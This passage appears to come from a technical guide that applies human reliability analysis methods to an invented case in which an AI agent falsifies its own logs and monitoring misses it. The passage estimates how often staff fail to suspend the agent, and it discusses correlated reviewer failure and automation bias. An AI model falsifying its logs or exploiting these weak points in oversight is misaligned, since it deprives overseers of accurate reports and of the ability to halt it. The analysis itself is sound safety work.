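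Evidence about shortened testing comes mostly from anonymous sources in press reports. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new OpenAI models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners and that automation had sped up testing. That may be true, but automated tests mainly find problems that somebody has thought to test for, and sycophancy was not one of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote publicly that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and that more work might reveal greater abilities.

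### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Some developers' safety frameworks account for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, under which the company would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace of development.

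The reasoning behind these clauses resembles Anthropic's defence of Fable, which was that withdrawing one model prevents little harm when other models can do the same things. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them stops, even if a joint halt would prevent a great deal of harm. A limit that applied to all developers would remove much of this excuse.

The argument also covers only harm that another model would cause anyway. In the worked case, a competitor's model will not damage these customers' servers. An analyst who finds a competitor clause in a developer's framework should therefore check whether it could affect the halt being analysed. OpenAI's clause concerns the safeguards a system requires and does not directly cover how quickly staff should suspend a misbehaving model.

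### Commercial reasons to stop

Developers have also accepted commercial costs out of caution. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests, noting that it could not recall the weights once they were public. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and began restoring the feature only in August. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable and Mythos is weaker evidence because it followed a government order.

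These cases show that developers sometimes stop, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how often staff considered a delay and rejected it. Most of them also concern products that customers did not yet depend on. Anthropic said in 2023 that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so competition partly determined when it stopped holding the model back.

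A company might also stop because of what an accident would cost it. If lawsuits and lost customers raised the developer's own loss in the worked case from 50 million dollars to 500 million, its threshold would fall from 17 percent to 10/510, or about 2 percent. The safety team's estimate of 5 percent would then justify a suspension on commercial grounds alone.

This works only if the people deciding expect those costs. Davis-Besse's two-year shutdown after workers found the hole cost more than 600 million dollars. FirstEnergy had a strong financial reason to inspect the lid properly years earlier, but its managers did not know how bad the damage was. Liability can make people more willing to act on a danger they recognise and may encourage them to look for one, but it can also make them reluctant to put their suspicions in writing.

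### A launch week in the worked case

In the worked case, no launch is pending and the incident lead keeps the authority, so the estimates of 30 percent for failed recognition and 17 percent for waiting too long still apply.

Now suppose, in an equally invented variation, that the developer is launching a new version of the agent that week. Half the safety team is busy testing it, so the median time for recognition rises from 24 to 32 hours. Then

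$$z = \frac{\ln(50/32)}{0.978} \approx 0.46$$

The chance of being too slow rises from 23 to about 32 percent. With the 10 percent chance of a persistent wrong reading included, recognition fails in about 39 percent of cases (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.32).

Because of the launch, an executive also insists on approving any suspension. The executive counts only the company's own loss of 50 million dollars and thinks a needless suspension would now cost 20 million, so the threshold is 20/70, or about 29 percent. To raise the probability of falsification from 5 percent to that threshold, the safety team would need evidence nearly eight times as likely under falsification as under a bug. An analyst could reasonably use 0.5, the top of the earlier range, for the chance that no order comes in time, but this would be too low if the team had little chance of finding such evidence or changing the executive's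 mind.

If a quarter of all such incidents fell in launch weeks, the average probability of failing to give the order would be 0.75 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.25. Launch weeks would account for about half of those failures.

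## Calculate the failure probability and compare methods

The estimates for recognition and willingness combine into a single figure for the worked case. In an ordinary week, staff fail to recognise the problem in time in about 30 percent of incidents, and a lead who knows about the danger fails to order a full suspension in about 17 percent. An order goes out in time only if neither happens, so

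$$P(\text{no order in time}) = 1 - (0.70 \times 0.83) \approx 0.42$$

That figure mixes several methods. An analyst might prefer to use one throughout, but the result depends heavily on which one. For the same invented incident, SPAR-H gives a failure probability of about 0.80, while THERP's diagnosis curve gives 0.00001.

### Rating the eight factors in SPAR-H

An analyst using SPAR-H divides a task into diagnosis and action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines diagnosis as all the thinking involved, from interpreting the evidence to deciding to act. The base error rate is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, where errors are simple slips such as turning the wrong dial.

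The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors. The SPAR-H manual of 2005 gives these multipliers for a reactor at power:

| Factor | Multipliers for diagnosis | Differences for action |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate: certain failure; barely adequate 10; nominal 1; extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 | 0.1 requires at least 5 times the time needed, and 0.01 at least 50 times |
| Stress | Extreme 5; high 2; nominal 1 | None |
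| Complexity | High 5; moderate 2; nominal 1; obvious diagnosis 0.1 | No "obvious" rating |
| Experience and training | Low 10; nominal 1; high 0.5 | Low 3 |
| Procedures | Not available 50; incomplete 20; available but poor 5; nominal 1; diagnostic 0.5 | No "diagnostic" rating |
| Ergonomics | Missing or misleading 50; poor 10; nominal 1; good 0.5 | None |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: certain failure; degraded 5; nominal 1 | None |
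| Work processes | Poor 2; nominal 1; good 0.8 | Poor 5; good 0.5 |

Whaley and colleagues advise leaving a factor at nominal unless the analyst has enough information to judge it and it really drives performance. In the worked case, four factors seem bad enough to change:

- Stress is high (2), because the situation is unfamiliar and a mistake could be very expensive.
- Complexity is high (5), because a logging bug and deliberate falsification would look much the same.
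- Procedures are incomplete (20). The developer's procedure names an incident lead, but it doesn't explain how to distinguish falsification from a bug or when the lead must act.
- Work processes are poor (2). This needs another invented detail: managers reward the support desk for closing customers' reports quickly.

The other four stay at nominal, though some are debatable. Staff have rehearsed only outages, so a strict analyst could rate training as low. But that gap is a large part of why the diagnosis is complex, and Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one weakness under two factors. The activity log is misleading, which could justify a multiplier of 50 for ergonomics. However, staff also have the customer's records, and the customer's report is the cue in the human failure event. There is no sign that anyone is ill or exhausted.

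Time is harder to rate. The guidance is to set aside enough time for the action, with some margin, and assign the rest to diagnosis. Suspending the model takes 6 hours, so setting aside 12 leaves 60 for diagnosis. The developer's plan allows 42 hours for everything before execution, including coordination. Having 60 hours for 42 hours of work counts as "extra" time, which would divide the failure rate by ten. But interruptions could easily add 30 percent, bringing the work to about 55 hours and leaving little margin, so nominal is the safer rating. If the work took twice as long as planned, it would need 84 hours and failure would be certain.

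### Calculating the SPAR-H result

The product of the multipliers, *F*, is 2 × 5 × 20 × 2 = 400. Multiplying it by the base rate gives 0.01 × 400 = 4, which can't be a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for this. If *N* is the base rate,

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{N \times F}{N \times (F-1) + 1} = \frac{0.01 \times 400}{0.01 \times 399 + 1} = \frac{4}{4.99} \approx 0.80$$

The correction multiplies the odds of failure by *F*. A base rate of 0.01 gives odds of 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 400 to 99, or about 4 to 1.

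The manual requires the correction when three or more factors are adverse. Whaley and colleagues apply it when the result would otherwise exceed 1. Both rules can produce odd results. Suppose only complexity and procedures were adverse. *F* would be 100, plain multiplication would give exactly 1.0, and neither rule would call for a correction. If the staff were also under high stress, *F* would be 200 and the corrected result would be 0.67, so a worse situation would have a lower probability of failure. An analyst can avoid this by always applying the correction, which hardly changes small probabilities. The following results all use it:

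| Change to the diagnosis ratings in the worked case (invented) | *F* | HEP for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0.80 |
| Work processes nominal | 200 | 0.67 |
| Extra time credited | 40 | 0.29 |
| Procedures adequate | 20 | 0.17 |
| Procedures adequate and work processes nominal | 10 | 0.09 |
| Training low | 4,000 | 0.98 |
| Misleading log counted under ergonomics | 20,000 | More than 0.99 |

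Two analysts who agree on every fact could therefore report 0.29 and 0.80 because one rates the time "extra" and the other "nominal". Whaley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can draw firm lines between these ratings.

The action part makes little difference. Platform engineers revoke credentials every week, so most factors are nominal, but they are under high stress (2) and have to find every running copy and scheduled task, which is moderately complex (2). The support desk's incentives don't affect them. The HEP for action is about 0.001 × 4 = 0.004. For the whole event, the analyst combines the two parts:

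$$\text{HEP} = 0.80 + 0.004 - (0.80 \times 0.004) \approx 0.80$$

According to Whaley and colleagues, analysts usually expect HEPs between 0.0001 and 0.1 for actions after an accident has begun. A result of 0.80 is far above that range. Analysts should probably treat it as a warning that the developer can't rely much on a person to halt the system, rather than as a measurement of how often such incidents would end badly.

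### The small weight given to organisational pressure

Repairing work processes lowers the HEP only from 0.80 to 0.67, while adequate procedures lower it to 0.17. The repairs differ mainly because poor work processes double the odds of a failed diagnosis, while an incomplete procedure multiplies them by 20. The correction formula also partly hides the benefit of each repair when the HEP is close to 1.

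Whaley and colleagues call work processes a "catch-all" factor, which also includes retaliation by managers, conflict between groups, indecision and failure to fix known problems. If a company had all of these faults but every other factor was nominal, the chance of a failed diagnosis would rise only from 1 to about 2 percent. The multiplier for action is larger, at 5, so in SPAR-H the organisation has more influence over whether engineers carry out an order correctly than over whether anyone gives it.

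The work processes factor also has no rating below "poor". In the launch-week variation, the stage-by-stage estimate rises from 0.42 to about 0.70 because the safety team has less time and an executive demands more evidence. An analyst who had already rated work processes as poor could not lower the rating further to account for the executive's demand, so SPAR-H would still give 0.80 unless the launch also changed another rating, such as available time.

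Pressure can also affect other ratings. For example, the procedure may be incomplete because nobody had time to finish it. Whaley and colleagues associate extreme stress with a threat to someone's professional status, so an analyst might rate the lead's fear of blame as extreme stress. Changing stress from high to extreme would raise the HEP to 0.91. But the stress factor concerns impaired performance, and a lead who delays a suspension to protect their career may be thinking clearly.

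The low result for adequate procedures is somewhat suspect for the same reason. None of the eight factors separately measures whether the lead wants to follow the procedure. The shift supervisor at Davis-Besse had a clear instruction to start feed and bleed but waited.

### The same case in IDHEAS-ECA

An IDHEAS-ECA analysis takes longer but distinguishes more causes. In the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), the total HEP combines the cognitive part, *P*<sub>c</sub>, with the chance of running out of time, *P*<sub>t</sub>:

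$$\text{HEP} = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

To find *P*<sub>c</sub>, the analyst breaks the response into critical tasks, all of which must succeed. The NRC recommends using as few tasks as possible and splitting one only when conditions differ between its parts. Suspending the model can be a single task, which may fail at any of the method's five stages. For each stage, the analyst considers failure on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded.

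The probability of each failure depends on 20 factors. Three of them set a base probability: how available and reliable the information is, how familiar the scenario is, and how complex the task is. The analyst combines them as separate chances of failure:

$$P_{\text{base}} = 1 - (1 - P_{\text{information}})(1 - P_{\text{familiarity}})(1 - P_{\text{complexity}})$$

The other 17 factors, such as training, staffing and fatigue, have weights (*w*) that increase the base probability:

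$$P_{\text{failure}} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} \times [1 + (w_1 - 1) + (w_2 - 1) + \dots]}{R}$$

The recovery factor, *R*, is 1 unless people have a realistic chance to notice and correct the failure. This requires a way to return to the correct course of action, a cue, someone responsible for watching for that cue, and enough time. The base data already reflect ordinary checking by colleagues, so crediting it through *R* would count it twice. In the worked case, *R* stays at 1 because nobody is responsible for reviewing a mistaken diagnosis.

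The understanding stage illustrates the formula. The relevant attributes are unreliable information, because the model writes its own log, and an unfamiliar scenario, because staff have rehearsed only outages. Complexity stays at its lowest value, 0.001, because the ambiguity comes from the unreliable log, which is already in the calculation. The procedure's lack of diagnostic advice adds a weight.

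A real analysis would take the numbers from the method's tables. Here they are invented, with 0.03 for information, 0.02 for familiarity and a weight of 2 for the procedure:

$$P_{\text{base}} = 1 - (0.97 \times 0.98 \times 0.999) \approx 0.050, \qquad P_{\text{failure}} \approx 0.050 \times 2 = 0.10$$

These inputs were chosen to match the earlier 10 percent chance of a persistent wrong reading, so the result does not independently support that figure. Matching them makes it easier to see what the other parts of the method contribute.

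| Stage | Main attribute in the worked case (invented) | Probability of failure | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The customer's report competes with routine ones | 0.003 | Hunter and colleagues' value for competing alarms |
| Understanding | Unreliable log, unfamiliar scenario, incomplete procedure | 0.10 | Invented |
| Decision | Stress and goals that are hard to rank | 0.036 | Inferred from Hunter and colleagues' harder feed-and-bleed scenario |
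| Execution | Many copies to suspend | 0.001 | Invented |
| Coordination | The order passes between teams that seldom work together | 0.02 | Invented |

The chance that at least one stage fails is

$$P_c = 1 - (0.997 \times 0.90 \times 0.964 \times 0.999 \times 0.98) \approx 0.15$$

For *P*<sub>t</sub>, the lognormal calculation already gives a 23 percent chance that recognition takes more than 50 hours and leaves too little time for the later stages. The total is then

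$$\text{HEP} = 1 - (0.85 \times 0.77) \approx 0.35$$

Different choices of attributes could not lower the HEP below 0.23 on these time assumptions, or below 0.14 with the narrower spread of recognition times. The time part alone gives these values, even if nobody makes a mistake.

The decision-stage probability is the easiest to dispute, because the 0.036 is for a trained reactor crew and the lead in the worked case has had no comparable training. Replacing it with 0.17, from the version of IDHEAS for reactors at power, raises the total from 0.35 to 0.44. This is close to the stage-by-stage estimate of 0.42, as expected, because most of the inputs are now the same.

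### Whether factors should add or multiply

SPAR-H multiplies its factors, whereas IDHEAS-ECA adds the increases from its weights. For *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied HRA methods, looking for evidence on how to combine such factors.

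The experts had no strong opinions about adding or multiplying, and mostly attributed the formula in their own method to historical convention. The papers that examined the question seemed to favour adding, but most of the experts also thought that the factors affect one another, which could be a reason to multiply. None of the methods that Baweja and colleagues discussed with them divided factors into base factors and modifiers as IDHEAS-ECA does. The reviewers concluded that both questions need more data.

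The answer could make a large difference. If an analyst added SPAR-H's four adverse multipliers in the way IDHEAS-ECA combines weights, the total would be

$$1 + (2-1) + (5-1) + (20-1) + (2-1) = 26$$

The HEP for diagnosis would be 0.01 × 26 = 0.26, about a third of the 0.80 that comes from multiplying. SPAR-H's developers intended the multipliers to be multiplied, so 0.26 isn't a valid result under the method. But the difference shows that a convention with little evidence behind it can affect the result as much as a disagreement about the incident.

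### Why THERP gives such a different answer

| Method | Estimate for the worked case (invented) | What mainly determines it |
|---|---|---|
| THERP's diagnosis curve | 0.00001 (upper bound 0.0003) | Time since a clear signal |
| IDHEAS-ECA | 0.35 | Slow recognition and a persistent wrong reading |
| Stage-by-stage estimate | 0.42 | Slow recognition and a reluctant lead |
| SPAR-H | 0.80 | An incomplete procedure |

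The THERP figure is the last value in the table, for about a day, and covers only diagnosis. The SPAR-H result is 80,000 times as large. An analyst can produce nearly all of that difference within SPAR-H by changing the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumptions about diagnosis | SPAR-H result |
|---|---|
| Expansive time and an obvious problem | 0.00001 |
| Nominal time and an obvious problem | 0.001 |
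| Nominal time and an ordinary problem | 0.01 |
| Nominal time and the four adverse factors in the worked case | 0.80 |

When time is ample and the problem is obvious, SPAR-H gives the same result as THERP. A problem counts as obvious only if there is a single event, the indications are clear, and the operators have experienced it before, at least in training. A falsified log reported by one puzzled customer fails at least two of those conditions. The two methods give different results for this incident mostly because the THERP reading treats it as a familiar reactor emergency.

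Agreement between the methods in the easy case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because SPAR-H's developers calibrated its base rates against THERP and a related method. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, noted that the SPAR-H manual doesn't clearly explain where its multipliers came from, and traced most of them to THERP too. If THERP's original numbers are wrong, SPAR-H's may well be wrong in the same way.

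A simpler reason to reject the THERP figure is that a credible estimate that small would have to consider events such as fatal heart attacks. Whaley and colleagues cite a rate of about one in a million per hour for men aged 40 to 50. A male incident lead of that age would therefore have about a 7 in 100,000 chance of dying of one during the 72 hours, seven times the THERP estimate for the whole team, although the deputy could take over. Because of such events, Whaley and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.00001 for any single HEP, and extending THERP's curve to 72 hours gives about half that.

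IDHEAS-ECA and SPAR-H differ much less, by a factor of a little over two. Part of the gap comes from how they handle time. SPAR-H puts the time available into one of five categories, so a small change in an estimate can change the result a lot. IDHEAS-ECA uses the whole distribution of response times, so the result changes only slightly when the median does. That makes IDHEAS-ECA the better choice for the worked case, although the analyst has to justify more numbers.

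### Reporting a range

Averaging the methods' estimates gives a result that depends on which average the analyst chooses. The ordinary mean of 0.00001, 0.35 and 0.80 is 0.38. The geometric mean, which analysts often use for probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude, is 0.014. Without the THERP figure, the geometric mean would be 0.53, so including a method whose assumptions clearly don't hold makes the risk look nearly 40 times smaller. It is better to report the THERP figure separately from the range and explain why it doesn't apply.

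The other estimates support a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. In the stage-by-stage calculation, a narrower spread of recognition times and a lead who understands the deadline give

$$1 - (0.78 \times 0.96) \approx 0.25$$

If the lead has an easy half measure and nobody to question it, the failure probability is 1 − (0.70 × 0.50) = 0.65. SPAR-H widens the range at both ends, from 0.17 with adequate procedures to 0.80 without them.

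These limits come from varying the assumptions, so they are not a 90 percent confidence interval. They also mix two kinds of uncertainty. Recognition times would vary from one incident to the next even if the analyst knew everything about the developer, but someone could find out whether the procedure is complete by reading it. The analyst should identify each kind, because investigation reduces only the second.

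For the worked case, a usable report might be:

When a model falsifies its logs and a customer reports it after monitoring has missed it, the developer fails to suspend every copy within 72 hours in about 40 percent of incidents. Varying the assumptions within reasonable limits gives a range of 20 to 80 percent. The estimate depends most on how long the developer takes to recognize the problem, whether the procedure explains what to do, and whether the lead knows the latest safe time to act.

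A range this wide can still settle some questions. If the developer's safety case depended on people failing in no more than one incident in ten, every value in the range would be too high. If the limit were half of incidents, the analysis could not show whether people met it, and the analyst should say so.

### Putting the result into the event tree

In the event tree, the HEP goes on the branch where people should suspend the model after automatic monitoring has failed. Suppose, again inventing the numbers, that the model starts falsifying its logs once in ten years and monitoring misses it 20 percent of the time. If a customer always reports the problem, the frequency of permanent damage is

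$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.008 \text{ per year}$$

or once in 125 years. The range of HEPs gives once in about 60 to 250 years. The THERP figure would give once in five million years, and a company that relied on it would probably decide that the problem needed no further attention.

Customers won't always report the problem, however, and the HEP applies only when one does. If 20 percent of incidents produce no report, and nobody halts the model without one, the probability that the model keeps running is

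$$0.2 + (0.8 \times 0.4) = 0.52$$

The frequency of permanent damage rises to about 0.01 per year. Including the missing reports in the HEP would give the same total, but it would count failures caused by reports that never arrived as the incident lead's errors.

The successful branch also needs a probability. An analyst can treat success as certain with little error when an HEP is 0.001, but here staff receive a report and suspend the model in time in only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent of the incidents that monitoring misses. After suspending a faulty model, they could still make the separate error of retraining it and restoring it without proper tests. If they did so 10 percent of the time, this path would have a frequency of 0.02 × 0.48 × 0.1, or about 0.001 per year. Treating the suspension as certain would roughly double that figure, because it would count incidents in which nobody suspended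 the model.

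## Adjust for failures that share a cause

In the worked case, a named deputy can order the suspension if the incident lead doesn't, but the estimate of 0.42 doesn't account for this. The lead, the deputy and perhaps an executive with the same power would probably all rely on the same report from the safety team. If the safety team mistakenly attributed the incident to a logging bug, none of them would see a reason to act. Treating their failures as unrelated would therefore probably understate the chance that all three fail. If each failed 10 percent of the time, for example, that assumption would imply that all three fail in only one incident in a thousand.

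The NRC's 1980 draft of the THERP handbook gives a simpler example. A technician uses one piece of test equipment to check the settings of three instruments. The draft gives the technician a 1 in 100 chance of setting up the equipment wrongly, which would make all three settings wrong unless the technician became suspicious. It assumes a 90 percent chance of suspicion when a second instrument also seems to need adjusting, so the technician gets all three wrong about once in 1,000 times. If the three errors were independent, each with a probability of 1 in 100, they would occur together once in a million times.

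### THERP's five levels of dependence

An analyst using THERP chooses one of five levels of dependence between two actions. The formulas below give the probability that a person fails after the previous person has failed, where *k* is the probability that the person would fail independently. The last two columns apply the formulas to three reviewers who would each independently fail 10 percent of the time.

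| Dependence | Probability of failure after a previous failure | Value when *k* = 0.1 | All three reviewers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.002 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Each formula moves the probability some of the way from *k* to 1. If *a* is the fraction of the distance,

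$$P(\text{fails} \mid \text{previous person failed}) = a + (1-a)k$$

The fraction is 5 percent for low dependence, about 14 percent for moderate and 50 percent for high. At high dependence, the probability that all three reviewers fail is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.03. This is lower than the 0.1 for a single reviewer, but about 30 times higher than it would be if the three were independent.

This calculation assumes that only the immediately preceding failure matters. The draft handbook concedes that this assumption is not entirely valid. A third reviewer who hears that two colleagues saw no problem may well be more reluctant to object than a reviewer who hears this from only one colleague.

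There is also little evidence for the percentages. The draft called them interim values, chosen to give believable answers. Placing low dependence a quarter of the way from *k* to 1 had been tried, but was judged to change the results too much. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades.

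Yang and Park tried to measure dependence from the errors student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. For the eight pairs of actions they list, the fraction *a* ranged from 20 to 100 percent, so every pair exceeded THERP's moderate level. These estimates are preliminary, since each comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures. They are also probably too high, because the list includes only pairs with at least one joint failure.

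They also assumed that a student unaffected by earlier errors would fail 1 time in 1,000, a value taken from SPAR-H. That seems low for students who failed the earlier action in 6 to 33 percent of trials. In the pair with the weakest dependence, students who failed the first action failed the second 20 percent of the time. If 20 percent was also their ordinary failure rate on the second action, the two actions were independent.

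### Why people reviewing an AI system may fail together

The most serious shared cause of failure among reviewers of an AI system is probably reliance on a single source of evidence. The draft handbook compares this to a firm that prepares tax returns. If a customer supplies false but believable records, the firm won't find the problem by rechecking its arithmetic. Three people who review a model's activity log are in the same position if the model writes the log.

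Repeating a check may not help either. According to the draft, someone who adds up a column of figures twice in the same direction is likely to repeat a mistake. Adding in the opposite direction makes the second check much more useful, and waiting a day makes the two additions almost independent. But a person who misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it again the next day. In the worked case, a deputy who rereads the safety team's findings might catch a wrong timestamp but still accept that a bug explains the missing entries.

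Reviewers who work for the same employer also share its incentives. The lead, the deputy and the executive would all have to explain a needless suspension that cost $10 million. Whaley and Kelly (2012) warn in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* that an organisation's culture can make different crews repeat the same error, even when they work far apart in time.

A shared deadline makes this worse. The longer the lead waits, the less time the deputy has to reach a different conclusion. The deputy may also defer to the lead, especially if they hear the lead's opinion before examining the evidence. THERP recommends assuming more dependence between people with similar status, training and responsibilities, and choosing the higher level of dependence when in doubt.

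Technical safeguards can have the same weakness. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety measures that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. They also compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of their failure modes. For example, developers may be unwilling to make the sacrifices that safety requires, and the same unwillingness could stop all three people from ordering a halt.

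### When to assume dependence

HRA methods differ in whether they assume dependence between actions when there is no specific evidence. THERP requires the analyst to justify treating actions as independent. For SPAR-H, Whaley and Kelly recommend assuming independence unless there is a compelling reason not to, usually a mistaken belief that persists from one event to the next. They recommend this because SPAR-H deals with whole human failure events, whereas THERP deals with small steps such as turning switches.

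One example is a reactor that lost coolant while it was shut down. The operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes, but the risk analysts also considered what would happen if operators did not believe the water level was falling. Eventually the pumps would begin to malfunction and set off alarms, which should convince the operators that they were losing coolant. The analysts could therefore treat the later action, injecting more water, as independent of the earlier misdiagnosis.

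The worked case has no such alarm. The model keeps writing misleading logs, its service appears normal, and the backups expire without an obvious sign. If the lead has misunderstood the situation, these are strong reasons to assume dependence between the lead's error and the deputy's. If the lead understood it but sent the suspension order to the wrong address, that slip would not make the deputy more likely to make a mistake.

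The SPAR-H estimate of 0.80 already includes the effects of high stress and an incomplete procedure, so neither justifies a further adjustment for dependence. A further adjustment might be justified if the deputy adopts a false belief from the lead.

### How IDHEAS-DEP treats a second decision maker

*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes the NRC's newer approach. The analyst works out how the first failure would change the situation for the next person, instead of choosing one of five levels of dependence. The two actions may involve the same equipment, people, location or procedure, or happen close together in time.

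The analyst first checks for complete dependence, which applies if both actions use the same procedure, a fault in that procedure probably caused the first failure, and nobody has a chance to recover. Recovery requires enough time, instructions for recovering, and people outside the crew who could notice the problem.

The worked case arguably meets all these conditions. The lead and the deputy use the same incomplete procedure, which doesn't say how to recover if the lead waits too long. If the case does meet them, the deputy would fail whenever the lead did, so having a deputy would not lower the failure probability.

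Suppose the developer corrects this by transferring the decision to the deputy at hour 60 and asking someone outside the incident team to check that it happens. The analyst can now combine the deputy's own failure probability, *P*<sub>2</sub>, with a value *P*<sub>d</sub> for each way in which the lead's failure makes the deputy's task harder:

$$P(\text{deputy fails} \mid \text{lead failed}) = 1 - (1-P_2)(1-P_{d1})(1-P_{d2})\dots$$

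For simplicity, assume that *P*<sub>2</sub> is 0.17, the same as for the lead. The lead's requests for one more test may have biased the deputy towards waiting, for which the method's lowest value is 0.05. The deputy also has only 12 hours to do perhaps 9 hours of deciding and carrying out the suspension. The method adds 0.1 when people have between one and two times as long as they need. The result is

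$$1 - (0.83 \times 0.95 \times 0.90) \approx 0.29$$

If the lead had convinced the deputy that the cause was a bug, the analyst could replace 0.05 with 0.3, the value for a wrong understanding of the situation. The deputy's failure probability would then be about 0.48. Both people would fail in 5 to 8 percent of the incidents in which the safety team had recognised the danger, compared with 3 percent if their failures were independent. A lead working alone would fail in 17 percent.

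Kichline and colleagues warn analysts not to adjust for difficulties that would have existed without the first failure. For example, the deputy was unfamiliar with falsified logs from the beginning, so this unfamiliarity should not raise the estimate again.

### Finding one cause that could defeat everyone

The Electric Power Research Institute released the final version of a different method in 2025. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) explains that older methods can require an analyst to examine tens of thousands of combinations of human failures. In the new method, the analyst groups actions that serve the same purpose and describes a believable cause that would make them all fail. The risk model then includes that cause as one more way for each action to fail.

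Their example has seven actions that protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps. The probability that operators would fail in the thinking needed for an action ranged from 0.00014 to 0.027. Multiplying all seven probabilities gives about three in a billion billion, which is too low to be credible. The most credible shared cause was that operators would concentrate on the wrong problem, and the method assigns this a probability of 0.0005 when they have less than an hour to recover. A quicker version of the method uses the lowest of the individual probabilities, 0.00014.

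Reviewers in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws in the method, but they wanted better documentation of the technical basis for choosing the groups. This matters because an analyst who doesn't think of a shared cause will leave it out of the model, although the method includes a small minimum probability for causes that nobody has identified.

In the worked case, the obvious shared cause is a safety team that has wrongly blamed a bug or hasn't finished its investigation. The estimated probability of this was 0.30. If *q* is the probability of the shared cause, and *n* people would otherwise fail independently with probability *r*, the probability that nobody orders a suspension is

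$$P(\text{no order}) = q + (1-q)r^n$$

With the lead alone, this gives 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.17, or the 0.42 calculated earlier. Three independent people would lower the probability only to about 0.30. If they were highly dependent because they all feared the cost of a suspension, it would be about 0.34. Giving more people the power to halt the model could not lower it below 0.30 while they all relied on the same safety team.

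The institute's value of 0.0005 would be a poor substitute for the 0.30 because it reflects decades of reactor design, training and operating experience. The institute's value is even lower for events lasting more than an hour, because an emergency team and additional crew should arrive with a fresh view. The hypothetical developer has no equivalent team.

### Automation bias

The developer could use a second AI model to look for falsified logs. Fatigue and career concerns wouldn't affect its judgments. But people who use automated advice may stop looking for problems themselves, a tendency called automation bias. They may miss a danger because the monitor raised no alarm, or accept a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

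*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews evidence from several fields. In one randomised study, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points compared with no advice. When the biased system explained its advice, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. In several other medical studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of cases after receiving automated advice.

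Some pilots said that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so when they faced one in a simulator. Experience reduces this automation bias but does not eliminate it. An experiment that Stein cites found that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag, so three people relying on one monitor may not be much safer than one person.

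Most of this research concerns decisions that people make in seconds or minutes. The lead in the worked case has longer, which should help, but Stein argues that slow work has its own dangers. People may gradually come to see checking a reliable system as a waste of time. If the monitor had been right for two years, staff could easily treat a lack of alerts as proof that the logs were accurate.

### Whether a human and an AI checker are safer together

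There is still a good argument for using both a person and an AI. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to calling an AI system unsafe merely because it misses many laboratory hazards. If a person misses 20 percent of hazards, an AI misses 30 percent, and their errors are independent, they both miss the same 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3), so the pair detects 94 percent.

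Radpour acknowledges that the errors must be only weakly correlated and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case. THERP's formulas show how much this matters:

| Dependence between the person and the AI | AI misses a hazard that the person missed | Both miss it | Pair detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30% | 6% | 94% |
| Moderate | 40% | 8% | 92% |
| High | 65% | 13% | 87% |
| Complete | 100% | 20% | 80% |

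The AI is therefore useful even at high dependence, provided that the person searches as carefully as before and acts on its warnings. Automation bias undermines the first of these assumptions. Suppose the person accepts every correct warning, and let *m* be the probability that the person misses a hazard when the AI has also missed it. The pair does better than the person alone if

$$0.30 \times m < 0.20, \quad \text{or} \quad m < 0.67$$

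The person must still find more than a third of the hazards that the AI misses. If the person stops looking whenever the AI is silent, the pair detects only 70 percent, less than the person would detect alone.

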